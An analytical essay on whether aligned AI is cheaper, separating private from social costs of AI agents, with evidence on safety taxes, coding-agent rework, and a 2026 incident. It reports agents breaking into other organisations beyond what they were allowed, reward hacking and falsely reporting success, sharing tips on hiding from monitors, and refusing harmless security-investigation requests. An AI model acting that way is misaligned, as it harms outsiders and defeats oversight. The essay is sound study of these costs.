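# Private and social costs in the claim that aligned AI is cheaper

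## The claim that aligned AI is cheaper, and two ways of counting cost

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend them to do. Researchers have usually expected it to take more engineering time or computing power, or to make a system perform slightly worse. They call this extra cost the alignment tax. Some researchers and companies now argue that the tax can be negative, making an aligned system cheaper than an unaligned one, because people have less of its work to check and redo, and less damage to repair.

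The developer is the firm that trains the AI system. The deployer is the firm that puts it into use, pays its running costs, and gets most of the savings on checking, rework and repairs. A third party is anyone the system affects other than its developer, deployer and customers. People who argue that aligned AI is cheaper rarely mention third parties, and it is far from obvious that third parties share in the savings.

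*Alignment can be the clean energy of AI*, an early 2025 essay from the company AE Studio, makes the case by analogy. For decades people dismissed clean power as an expensive luxury. Then the price of solar power fell from $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30, and in many regions solar and wind now undercut fossil fuels. AE Studio thinks alignment could go the same way once reliable decisions have commercial value. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Researchers developed it to make models less toxic and dangerous. Leading AI companies adopted it mostly because it also made the models better at their tasks. (AE Studio concedes that methods like this are unlikely to be enough for systems much smarter than people.)

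Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, makes a similar claim about its sales. Kahn's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* (2025) quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, telling Fortune that "Businesses value trust and reliability." Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) adds, from the same interview, that companies want models that people can easily control and understand, and that Amodei argued such models are also necessary to avoid disaster.

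That further step needs its own argument. Sales figures can show that businesses want controllable models, but not that the quality they pay for is the same one that prevents disasters. With solar power, the product people buy also lowers emissions, whatever their motives, because a solar panel burns no fuel. AE Studio cites Georgetown, a conservative city in Texas that moved to renewable power in 2015 because the prices were lower and steadier. People far from Georgetown still gain from the lower emissions. An AI system that rarely makes mistakes in its owner's work doesn't necessarily benefit anyone else, and it may even serve its owner in ways that harm other people. Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit call alignment with the owner's goals direct alignment, as opposed to social alignment, where the system's goals also take account of the other people it affects.

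### Cheaper for whom, compared with what, and over what period

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, alignment researcher Jan Leike divides the alignment tax into three parts. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the money and effort spent aligning the model, including researchers' time, computing power, and pay for the people who give feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay before a newly trained model is aligned well enough to use. A deployer notices the performance tax because it gets a weaker product. The developer pays for the alignment work and has to wait until the model is ready.

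Alignment can save the deployer money while costing the developer money. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus called safety work "resource-intensive" and its returns unclear. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research went to safety. A developer recovers such spending only if customers will pay for the result, and a more expensive model can still lower a customer's total bill. In late 2025, according to Kahn, rival models were considerably cheaper than Claude, and most large business customers were willing to pay more for even a slight gain in accuracy on essential tasks.

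The choice of comparison matters just as much. The wiki of the online forum LessWrong defines the alignment tax as the extra cost of making a system aligned, relative to the cost of building an unaligned alternative. It describes two extremes. Under "No Tax", alignment does not reduce performance, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. Under "Max Tax", alignment destroys all performance, so the only options are an unaligned system or no benefit from AI. *The case for a negative alignment tax* adds a case beyond No Tax, in which alignment makes the system more capable.

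All of these use an unaligned twin as the baseline, meaning a system with the same abilities and worse behaviour. A firm buying software may be replacing something quite different. Suppose it switches from a tool that only suggests lines of code to a well-aligned agent that writes programs and runs them on the internet. The agent may save a great deal of money, but it can also crash a stranger's website, which the old tool could not do because it never contacted any. The agent does less harm to outsiders than its unaligned twin would, but more than the tool it replaced. If the firm would otherwise deploy nothing, all of the agent's harms and benefits count as additions.

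The measured cost also depends on the period counted. A developer pays for training before it sells anything, a deployer sees savings within months, and some harms take years to surface. Rare losses are especially easy to miss. If a loss has a 1 in 500 chance of happening each year, a ten-year ledger will show no such loss about 98% of the time, and a firm that judges by that ledger would conclude that the risk costs nothing.

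### The cost identity

Economists count a rare loss at its expected cost, which is the chance of the loss multiplied by its size. They also distinguish private cost, which is the total a given firm bears, from social cost, which is the total everyone bears, with each cost counted once.

- C is the cost of building, running and overseeing the AI system.
- D is the firm's own expected loss from the system's errors.
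- H is the external harm: the expected harm to people outside the firm, before any compensation.
- λ (lambda) is the internalised share, the fraction of H that comes back to the firm through damages, fines or lost business.

Then:

Private cost = C + D + λH

Social cost = C + D + H

Gap = (1 − λ)H

If λ is 1, the firm pays for all the harm it does and the gap is zero. If λ is 0, the firm can ignore H. People outside the firm include customers and third parties, and λ is probably higher for customers because they can take their business elsewhere.

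Economists call harm to third parties an externality. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (2025), a paper on markets for AI data, defines the term as a cost or benefit to third parties who did not consent to it. A firm "internalises" the cost to the extent that it has to pay it. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) makes a similar distinction between an AI agent that diverts its owner's resources, which belongs in D, and one that imposes costs on other firms, which belongs in H.

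In an invented example, a small software studio uses a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs on its own. C is the agent's annual cost of $20,000, made up of a $12,000 fee to the developer, which just covers the developer's own costs, and $8,000 of staff time spent checking the agent's work. Each year there is a 2% chance that the agent deletes the studio's files, which would cost $100,000 to recreate, so D is $2,000. There is also a 5% chance that the agent, while collecting prices, floods an online grocer's website with requests and knocks it offline. The grocer, which has no connection to the studio, would lose $60,000 in spoiled food and wasted work, so H is $3,000.

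Suppose the grocer identifies the studio and recovers its full loss one time in five, so λ is 0.2. The studio's private cost is $20,000 + $2,000 + $600, or $22,600. The social cost is $25,000. The grocer bears the $2,400 difference.

It is tempting to think that damages make the harm go away. They don't. If the studio pays the grocer $60,000, the grocer is whole again and the studio is $60,000 poorer, but the food has still spoiled. The payment is a transfer: it changes who bears the loss and leaves the total alone. Anyone who adds the grocer's loss to the studio's payment has counted the same food twice. This is why λ appears in private cost and is absent from social cost. (Lawyers' hours are another matter. They use up real work, so they add to the total.)

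Damages can still lower social cost by changing what the firm does beforehand. Suppose the studio could limit how many requests the agent sends per second. The limit would slow the work at a cost of $1,000 a year and halve the chance of a crash, which would cut H by $1,500. Social cost would fall by $500. At λ = 0.2, however, the studio would spend $1,000 to save $300, so it leaves the limit off. It would pay for the limit only if λ were above two thirds.

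*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) presents a formal model of cyber risk with nearly the same structure, in which attackers compromise a firm's AI agent. If p is the chance of a breach, L is the firm's loss and e is the damage to outsiders per dollar of that loss, then total expected damage is (1 + e)pL, but the firm counts only pL. In the symbols above, D is pL, H is epL and λ is zero. The paper proves that the socially best level of deployment is never higher than the level the firm chooses, and can be lower.

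In the model, outside damage is a fixed multiple of the firm's own loss, so whatever reduces D reduces H in the same proportion. The studio's two accidents are not linked in this way. If the studio buys a good backup system, deleted files become a minor nuisance and D falls almost to zero, but the grocer's website is as likely to crash as before. The claim that cheap alignment protects the public depends on how often D and H fall together, which is an empirical question.

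### How contracts move costs between developer and deployer

The developer has private costs of its own. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes a warning to investors that Anthropic might have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense". The studio doesn't directly bear that expense, and the developer doesn't have to pay for the studio's deleted files unless a contract or a court requires it.

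Contracts often say otherwise. A developer may promise to compensate customers for lost data or to defend them against outsiders' claims. It may also cap what it owes and leave the rest to the deployer. Here are the studio's expected yearly costs again under four arrangements, with the $12,000 fee held fixed.

| Arrangement | Studio | Developer, after the fee | Grocer | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
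| Nobody pays damages | $22,000 | $0 | $3,000 | $25,000 |
| Studio pays the grocer's successful claims | $22,600 | $0 | $2,400 | $25,000 |
| Studio pays those claims; developer covers lost files | $20,600 | $2,000 | $2,400 | $25,000 |
| Developer covers both | $20,000 | $2,600 | $2,400 | $25,000 |

The studio's AI costs fall by $2,600 a year between the second row and the last, so the studio could truthfully say that its agent had become cheaper. But the agent hasn't changed, and it deletes and crashes things as often as before. A sensible developer would also raise its fee to cover the new promises, which would wipe out most of the studio's saving.

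These contracts are useful when they put a loss on the party best able to prevent it. The developer can retrain the model for every customer at once, while the studio is better placed to keep backups. But the grocer is not a party to the contracts, and however the two firms divide λH, the remaining (1 − λ)H stays with the grocer. The firms can even make the grocer worse off by leaving the firm with less money to pay its claims.

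### Harms that rarely come back to the firm

The value of λ was assumed in the studio example, but in practice it depends on the kind of harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that drew on more than 100 experts, describes a market failure in which companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace to their source.

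Each of these lowers λ without lowering H. If a million people lose a dollar each, hardly any will hire a lawyer. If the damage appears ten years later, the product will be gone, and perhaps the company too. A grocer whose website has collapsed may see only a flood of requests from rented servers, with no way to tell whose agent sent them. A firm that minimises its private cost will therefore spend too little on preventing such harms, even if everyone who works there is competent and well-meaning. When losses are very large, the firm's private cost is also limited because it cannot pay out more than it has.

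Bengio and colleagues give the example of AI systems that people use to make sexual images of someone without consent. The victim bears psychological and social costs that are not part of the cost of developing the product. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a longer list of costs that AI firms do not fully bear, including carbon emissions, water depletion, misinformation and leaks of private information. Better alignment would help with some of these more than others, since even an aligned model needs electricity and cooling water.

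Courts could in principle raise λ, and victims can already sue AI companies under existing law. Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether that law is adequate. Harms are hard to trace to particular design choices, partly because companies do not publish everything about how they manage risk, and responsibility is spread over developers, application builders, deployers and users. Bengio and colleagues also say that a firm may lose market share to a less cautious competitor if it delays a release for more testing.

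A company can also care about H for reasons other than λ. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which under Delaware law must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of those its conduct materially affects, and a stated public purpose. Directors who take that duty seriously might pay for the limit on requests even at λ = 0.2. But the directors largely decide how much weight outsiders get, and a competitor with an ordinary charter has no such duty.

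## What the deployer saves and spends

The claim that alignment pays for itself goes back to InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI built from its language model GPT-3. GPT-3 had learned to continue text from the internet, not to do what a customer asks. When someone asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it produced three more requests for stories. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt to fix this. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's attempts from best to worst. The researchers trained a scoring model to predict those rankings, then trained GPT-3 to produce answers with high scores.

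The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When the models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. On tasks such as summarising, where answers should use only information from the source text, InstructGPT's answers included made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3's.

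The computing power needed to run a model grows roughly in proportion to its number of parameters. A customer who was happy with the small model could therefore have cut the cost of inference, the computing used for each answer, by a factor of around a hundred. Few customers could have saved that much, because nearly half of the prompts asked for open-ended writing, where manner matters a lot, and a small model can write more pleasant answers yet still be unable to do everything the large one can.

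For the largest model, the extra training took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3. Learning from the contractors' examples took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and learning from their rankings took 60, against 3,640 for GPT-3. (One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a day.) These figures leave out wages. Jan Leike, one of InstructGPT's creators, guesses in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that its total development cost was 5–20% of GPT-3's. He thinks most of that cost would have been the same for a model ten times larger or smaller. Deployers pay their share of it through the developer's price.

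InstructGPT also got worse at some tasks. Ouyang and colleagues called these losses an alignment tax, and they reversed most of them by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the new training. The scores below are for the largest models, with worked examples in the prompt.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | After training on rankings | With original text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
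| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Mixing in the original text worked less well as a repair without worked examples. The score on DROP still fell from 27.5 to 15.2.

### Putting a price on lost performance

Of Leike's three taxes, the development tax is already in money and the time-to-deployment tax is in months. The performance tax is measured in benchmark scores, which are hard to enter in a firm's accounts, but Leike proposes converting it to the extra inference the aligned model needs to match the unaligned model's score. If the aligned model has to answer every question twice and keep the better answer, the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, the tax is 30%, because it makes three extra attempts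 on each of the harder tasks. (Leike writes 40%, which counts all four attempts.) A firm that spends $60,000 a year on inference would enter the 30% tax as $18,000.

This works only if more attempts help and someone can tell which attempt is best, and judging them may cost money. It would be a poor way to estimate the cost of refusals, because a model that refuses a harmless request once will probably refuse it again.

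Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax could be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch between language models. His example is DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with tighter safety restrictions than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. Those two saw wider use, although the products also differed in other ways.

The delay from alignment work has been getting shorter. OpenAI took about nine months to align GPT-3 and later needed about three for a comparable job, because it could reuse code and data. Leike doubts that this will last. Once models do work that people struggle to judge, developers will need new methods and tools, and the delay may grow again.

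### A profitable part and a costly part

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay from September 2024, takes InstructGPT's training method as its main example. GPT-4 after such training is both safer and far more useful than the raw model. According to the essay, rewarding each step of a model's reasoning, rather than only the final answer, also made OpenAI's o1 better at solving problems and brought a fourfold improvement on a hard test of resistance to misuse. One reader noted that OpenAI had not confirmed using this practice for o1. The essay concedes that developers will still face trade-offs at the margin, but expresses the hope that some techniques improve both safety and usefulness, so that companies adopt them out of self-interest and AI becomes less dangerous.

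Several readers replied that raters in this method reward a model both for following instructions and for refusing harmful requests. Following instructions makes the model more useful, but the refusals make it less useful to anyone who wants those requests met and sometimes to people with innocent requests. A developer could keep the gain in usefulness without the refusals by telling raters to reward only helpfulness. One reader expected this to improve the model's abilities rather than hurt them.

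I think of this as a question about the baseline, and the objection seems right about it.

For a deployer, the tempting alternative to GPT-4 is a model that follows instructions just as well and refuses nothing, not a raw text predictor. Compared with that model, refusals cost the deployer something. The essay concedes that it may be too simple to credit a whole technique with a negative tax, but still predicts that researchers will find techniques, invented for safety, that developers will have to include.

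InstructGPT's results support the objection. Ouyang and colleagues had their contractors put helpfulness first in training, and they let the model comply with harmful requests. When they told the model to be biased, its output scored 0.40 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.29 for GPT-3. The well-known saving therefore came from direct alignment, where a system does what its operator wants. It is little evidence of what protecting anyone else would cost.

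Many people who make the claim would gain if it were accepted. OpenAI was selling access to InstructGPT when it published these results, and Anthropic sells Claude as a reliable product. AE Studio does alignment research and wants governments to fund more of it. Its *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* lists ten studies in which alignment improves performance, and asks for grants, computing credits and preferential contracts. Several of the studies present methods for getting more mathematics or planning problems right. These methods may well save a deployer money, but a company with no interest in safety would have wanted them anyway.

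### Safety training, reasoning and refusals

Researchers can isolate the effect of safety training on a model's abilities by training a finished model on safety data alone. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this with a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. They trained it on 1,000 harmful questions paired with short refusals, which took ten minutes on eight processors. The rate of harmful answers to a separate set of harmful questions fell from 60% to under 1%. But the model's average score on three mathematics and science tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the 40.8% that its predecessor had scored before any training in reasoning. Training on examples with longer reasoning before the refusal lowered the average score by only seven points, but the model still gave harmful answers 31% of the time.

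Newer methods avoid most of this loss. At each training step, *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) computes one adjustment to improve safety and another to improve reasoning. When the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety adjustment that would damage reasoning. Average scores on mathematics, coding and general knowledge rose by 1.5 points in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, fell by 0.7 in one with 7 billion and rose by 0.5 in one with 14 billion. Rival safety methods lowered the 7-billion model's average by between 2 and 6 points. A 671-billion-parameter model trained with the new method lost 1.3 points on a general knowledge test. Training it required 1,024 processors, compared with eight for the smaller models.

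Other work also finds small effects. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic text to a model's original training data to improve its later behaviour had only a marginal effect on general abilities. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that a slight loss remained even after the best repairs. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a later survey, finds no grounds for assuming that a loss is unavoidable, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together. On this evidence, although carelessness can ruin a model in ten minutes, a careful developer can keep the loss to a point or two.

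Refusals are harder to fix. Researchers measure them with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a stuck computer program. Sun and colleagues' 7-billion model refused about 5% of such prompts before safety training and 48% afterwards. Extra training on harmless examples brought this down to 22%, and cost about three points of safety. (The safety scores of the model in the reasoning comparison match those of the version that refused 48%, so the good reasoning scores and the lower refusal rate probably belong to different versions.)

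*Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) had more success. Its method starts some training answers with harmful reasoning that the model has to recover from, and mixes in ordinary tasks. This improved safety and helpfulness and preserved mathematical ability, while methods that used only safety data made models less helpful. Real customers send far fewer of these look-alike prompts than the tests contain, so refusals cost most firms little. A security company or a poison-control centre would receive such prompts much more often.

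### Rework, false success and outages

Deployers spend more on people's time than on the model. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from open-source developers who volunteered their logs. Only 59% of the code that agents wrote ended up in the developers' saved work. Users corrected the agent, reported a failure or interrupted it in half of all turns. In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, 100 lines of finished code took a median of $2.71 in model costs and 10.7 minutes. If a programmer who costs $80 an hour watched for those minutes, the time would cost about $14. Cutting that time by a fifth would save more than the $2.71 spent on the model.

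Better alignment might remove something like a third of the corrections developers make to coding agents. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found 16,118 moments across 20,574 sessions when a developer objected to what an agent had done. In 36% of them, the agent had failed to follow an instruction it had clearly received. Another 18% involved faulty code, which is more a matter of skill. The estimate of a third is only a rough guess, because the study did not compare aligned agents with unaligned ones and missed errors that developers quietly fixed themselves.

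Tang and colleagues also come closest to measuring outages. Of the 16,118 episodes, 90.5% led only to lost effort and trust, and 8.4% did damage that was easy to reverse. Eleven episodes, or 0.07%, did damage that was hard to reverse, as when an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work. These proportions are approximate, because an AI model assigned the labels and matched human experts on severity only 64% of the time. In 91% of the cases where the logs show a problem being resolved, the agent fixed it only after the user objected, so a firm that stopped watching its agents would probably see more damage.

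Reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a measure without doing the intended task, hides the need for rework until later. A coding agent might write a program that passes the tests it can see but fails when a customer uses it. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a description of a program and some visible tests, then runs hidden tests that combine the same features the way a real user would. It measures reward hacking as the gap between the two scores.

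The gap can be large enough to matter to a buyer. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, re-ran Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on a set of programming problems under stricter conditions. The model's score fell from 91.2% to 82.0%, so about one in ten of its apparent successes disappeared. Cursor sells a competing model, but it also reported that its own model had the largest gap on another benchmark, which makes the finding more credible. An agent that stopped cheating would score lower on the loose version of such a test. The drop would look like an alignment tax, even though it would save the deployer from discovering the failures later.

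Developers' objections per turn fell between February 2025 and April 2026, according to Tang and colleagues. Ignored constraints and false progress reports made up a growing share of the problems and faulty code a shrinking one, perhaps because code that passes tests is easier to reward in training than honest reporting.

### Human review and monitoring

Software teams usually review each other's work through pull requests, which are changes submitted for approval. AI has added to this work. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) cites data on more than 10,000 developers in which time spent reviewing each pull request rose 91% in teams that used AI heavily. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review than human-written code. Better alignment might reduce this extra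 work, but these figures don't show by how much because they only compare more AI with less AI.

*Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) finds that agents' pull requests tend either to go through at once or to fail repeatedly, a split that averages don't show. Most of the savings from better alignment would come from turning the repeated failures into quick approvals, though someone would still have to read the easy pull requests to find out that they are easy.

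Many projects save money by reviewing less. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), about 39% of 33,596 pull requests by agents had any recorded review, and AI agents were the only reviewers for 59% of those. Some maintainers may have read pull requests without leaving a comment. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) also finds that agents' pull requests get less review than people's, although the share is rising. This saving is not evidence that the projects' agents have become more trustworthy.

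Automated monitoring is a cheaper substitute, but its quality is uncertain. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) studied 3,109 pull requests and found that projects accepted 45% of those reviewed only by AI, compared with 68% of those reviewed only by people. The AI reviewers often left comments that nobody could act on. Projects may also send their less promising changes to AI reviewers, which would explain part of the difference.

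A better-aligned agent ought to need less monitoring, but the first improvements in alignment may not save the deployer any money. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 real sessions. A firm that wants to catch every case has to check all its sessions, because it doesn't know which ones are affected. If better alignment halves the rate, the firm still has to check them all. It saves money only once the rate is low enough that it can check a sample instead.

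Monitoring also adds to the inference bill. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues) sampled 13 million sessions of GitHub's Copilot agent from June 2026, which used 95 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). That is about 7 million tokens a session, so a monitor that processed even a tenth as many would handle 700,000. Alignment can increase the agent's own token use if it makes the agent stop to check its plan, or reduce it if it helps the agent get the job right the first time.

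### One firm's yearly account

Suppose a company has ten programmers who each cost $80 an hour, and its agent proposes 4,000 changes a year. All the figures below are invented, with the evidence above as a rough guide.

| Yearly cost to the company | Ordinary agent | Better-aligned agent |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training, through the developer's price | $0 | $3,000 |
| Inference | $60,000 | $63,000 |
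| Human review | $80,000 | $72,000 |
| Rework | $48,000 | $32,000 |
| Outages | $12,000 | $8,000 |
| Refusals of harmless requests | $400 | $1,600 |
| Monitoring | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | $210,400 | $189,600 |

The better-aligned agent needs 5% more inference than the ordinary agent. Reviewers spend 15 minutes on each of the ordinary agent's changes and 10% less on each of the better-aligned agent's. With the ordinary agent, 1,200 changes a year need half an hour of rework each, and better alignment reduces that number by a third. Outages cost $2,000 each and fall from six a year to four. Refusals rise from 20 to 80, and each wastes 15 minutes. The company doesn't change its monitoring. It pays no damages to outsiders, so λ is zero and its private cost is C + D.

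Better alignment saves this company $20,800 a year, or about 10%. Most of that comes from rework and review, where the evidence is thinnest. If reviewers kept reading every change as carefully as before, the saving would shrink to $12,800. If the aligned model also needed 30% more inference instead of 5%, as in Leike's example, it would cost the company $2,200 a year more than the ordinary agent. With either agent, the company could save far more by dropping human review, at least until a serious error got through.

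## Costs that misbehaving AI agents impose on outsiders

The company in that account paid no damages, so its figures did not include harms to outsiders. Several incidents in 2026 show some of the harms such figures omit, though few come with a monetary estimate.

The most serious incident began inside OpenAI in July 2026, during a test of how well its models could exploit software flaws. The models ran with fewer safeguards than the versions customers use. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents stuck on those tasks looked for answers on other companies' computers, and over several days they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data and collected credentials for internal systems.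 On the way to Hugging Face, they took control of part of an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company found no sign of tampering with its public models or datasets.

The agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to complete a task that OpenAI had set. Nobody told them to attack it, so this is a different problem from an operator deliberately using an AI system against a victim. OpenAI thinks a main cause was reward hacking, which also creates rework for deployers. Here it didn't raise the score, since most of the agents already had an answer that OpenAI's marking software would have accepted. They kept going because some of them had read online about a stricter version of the test and wrongly assumed that OpenAI used it.

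The agents first did damage at OpenAI itself, where their activity took down an internal service that supplied software packages on July 4. The security team opened an incident the next day, and later rebuilt the service and let the tests resume. The people in charge did not realize that agents had also been communicating with one another and reaching the internet, although another team had noticed signs of both in late May. The agents were online again by July 8 and deep inside Hugging Face's systems by July 12. In the cost identity, the repair addressed D, OpenAI's own loss, but left H, the harm to outsiders, largely unchanged.

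OpenAI ran monitors that read agents' reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but not during these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that the instructions and software around the ChatGPT product can make models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test. Customers were buying that protected product, and the incident did not affect their data or service. A company deploying OpenAI's models could therefore have had no problems with them in July, while OpenAI's own agents were breaking into another company.

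### What a notification means

OpenAI then searched its records for other cases. It had notified more than 100 organisations by September 26, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). It notifies a site when its models may have bypassed security controls or made a service less available, or when their misbehaviour otherwise harmed the site. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reports that some of the sites belong to governments and universities, partly because models doing research often look for authoritative sources. OpenAI generally withholds the names of the organisations it notifies.

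OpenAI says a notification does not necessarily mean that anyone compromised a system or stole private data, according to TechCentral.ie's *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars*. The known cases vary a good deal. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) describes agents that tried and failed to breach the US Department of Education's website, and others that copied public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission. In Australia, agents got into a government portal for Medicare statistics and opened non-public files, though no individual's medical records.

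The count also leaves out some incidents. OpenAI decided that one of the first four Australian incidents was too minor to meet its threshold. On September 29, three days after the count stopped, it learned that agents had obtained unpublished bushfire data from a New South Wales government site in June. So fewer than 100 organisations were damaged, but more than 100 may have been affected.

### Who paid for what

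| Who bore the cost | What they paid for | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Computing to search its records | Over $500,000 a day |
| OpenAI | Delayed research, and staff moved to security work | None |
| Hugging Face | Investigation, containment, replacing credentials | None |
| Hugging Face's users | Replacing access tokens, checking accounts | None |
| Moderators of a German wiki | Deleting pages that agents had filled | None |
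| Australian governments | Investigation, an official review, checks of old systems | None |
| Other notified organisations | Finding out whether anything had happened | None |

By early August OpenAI had spent 3 million GPU hours on its investigation (GPUs are the chips that run AI models). Three infrastructure experts valued this at between $4 million and $15 million, depending on the chips, according to Forlini's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026). The search later widened to about 50 petabytes of records. The review costs over $500,000 a day, according to an OpenAI figure reported by the Guardian and cited in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026). That figure covers only computing power and is a fraction of the company's daily revenue, according to Geekweek's Polish report *Kryzys bezpieczeństwa w OpenAI. Autonomiczne agenty wymknęły się spod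 kontroli*. OpenAI expects the review to take months. At $500,000 a day, ninety days would cost $45 million before any salaries.

Forlini warns that OpenAI may have taken the computing power from its research budget instead of buying more. That would add no accounting expense, but it would still have an economic cost because the same chips could have been used for research. OpenAI also paused a kind of training on the models it was preparing to release, and its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold in late August. It described the cost as significant but gave no figure.

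Hugging Face's costs are harder to reconstruct. The company had to work through more than 17,000 actions by the intruders, Jacobs writes in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*. Commercial AI tools refused to help because they could not tell an investigation of an attack from an attack, so Hugging Face turned to GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model it could run on its own machines. Refusals of harmless requests cost the ten programmers in the invented account at most $1,600 a year, but they are more serious for a company trying to get an intruder out of its servers.

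The company passed some of the work on to its users. Android Central's *OpenAI helps address a terrible AI security flaw following Hugging Face incident* reports that the company advised them to replace their access tokens (the keys that let programs into an account) and review recent activity. Nobody has published how many did so. If 100,000 people spent ten minutes each and their time was worth $50 an hour, they would have lost about $830,000 in total. Each would have lost about $8, too little to be worth seeking compensation for.

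A milder form of damage is what OpenAI calls "agent spam", posts that its models leave on other people's sites and that somebody has to clean up. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers found more than 15,000 edits on one German wiki by AI agents that were swapping tips on cheating and on hiding from human monitors. Moderators began deleting the pages in June, and the agents tried to carry on elsewhere. Checking every edit at 20 seconds each would take about 83 hours, though deleting whole pages is quicker. If the moderators were volunteers, their time will not appear in anyone's accounts.

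*OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that agents also posted images from OpenAI's users to hosting sites, and that OpenAI has since had to remove them. Those users are OpenAI's customers, but anyone else in the images is a third party.

In Australia, taxpayers bore the costs. Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare portal, had to investigate. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and told agencies to check their older technology for weaknesses. Old systems need checking anyway, so OpenAI's agents caused only part of the cost of those checks.

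OpenAI's costs quite possibly exceed everyone else's combined. Suppose each of 100 notified organisations used two days of a security analyst's time at $100 an hour. Together they would spend $160,000, which OpenAI spends on its review in less than eight hours. Hugging Face must have spent far more than two days, but it would have to spend tens of millions of dollars to match OpenAI. These estimates exclude the value of the private data to its owners and the lost confidence of the sites' users.

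They also measure only what happened in one year, whereas H includes worse outcomes that could have happened. The agents at Hugging Face were trying to get the answers to a test, and they left the public models alone. Forlini notes that the next weakness agents find could be in a bank or a hospital. A loss there could be so large that it is unclear who could pay for it or insure against it.

### Late discovery and unknown culprits

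Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. According to SFist's *OpenAI Says Its Technology Acted on Its Own* (2026), Hugging Face suspected a major AI company because the attack was so sophisticated, but suspicion alone is not enough to make anyone cover the costs. OpenAI's own alarm went off on July 19. The company traced the intrusion to its own agents the next day and said so publicly on July 21. If OpenAI had kept no usable records, Hugging Face might still not know who was responsible.

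Notification took much longer in the Medicare case. TechRadar's *This situation is obviously unacceptable* reports that an agent got into the portal on June 18, during an internal OpenAI test in which it had to research public spending on medicine. OpenAI found out on August 11 and told Services Australia on September 10, 84 days after the intrusion and 30 days after learning of it. It sent the notice by email to a public mailbox where researchers usually report security flaws. OpenAI said it had wanted to give a full account but conceded that it should have shared its early findings sooner.

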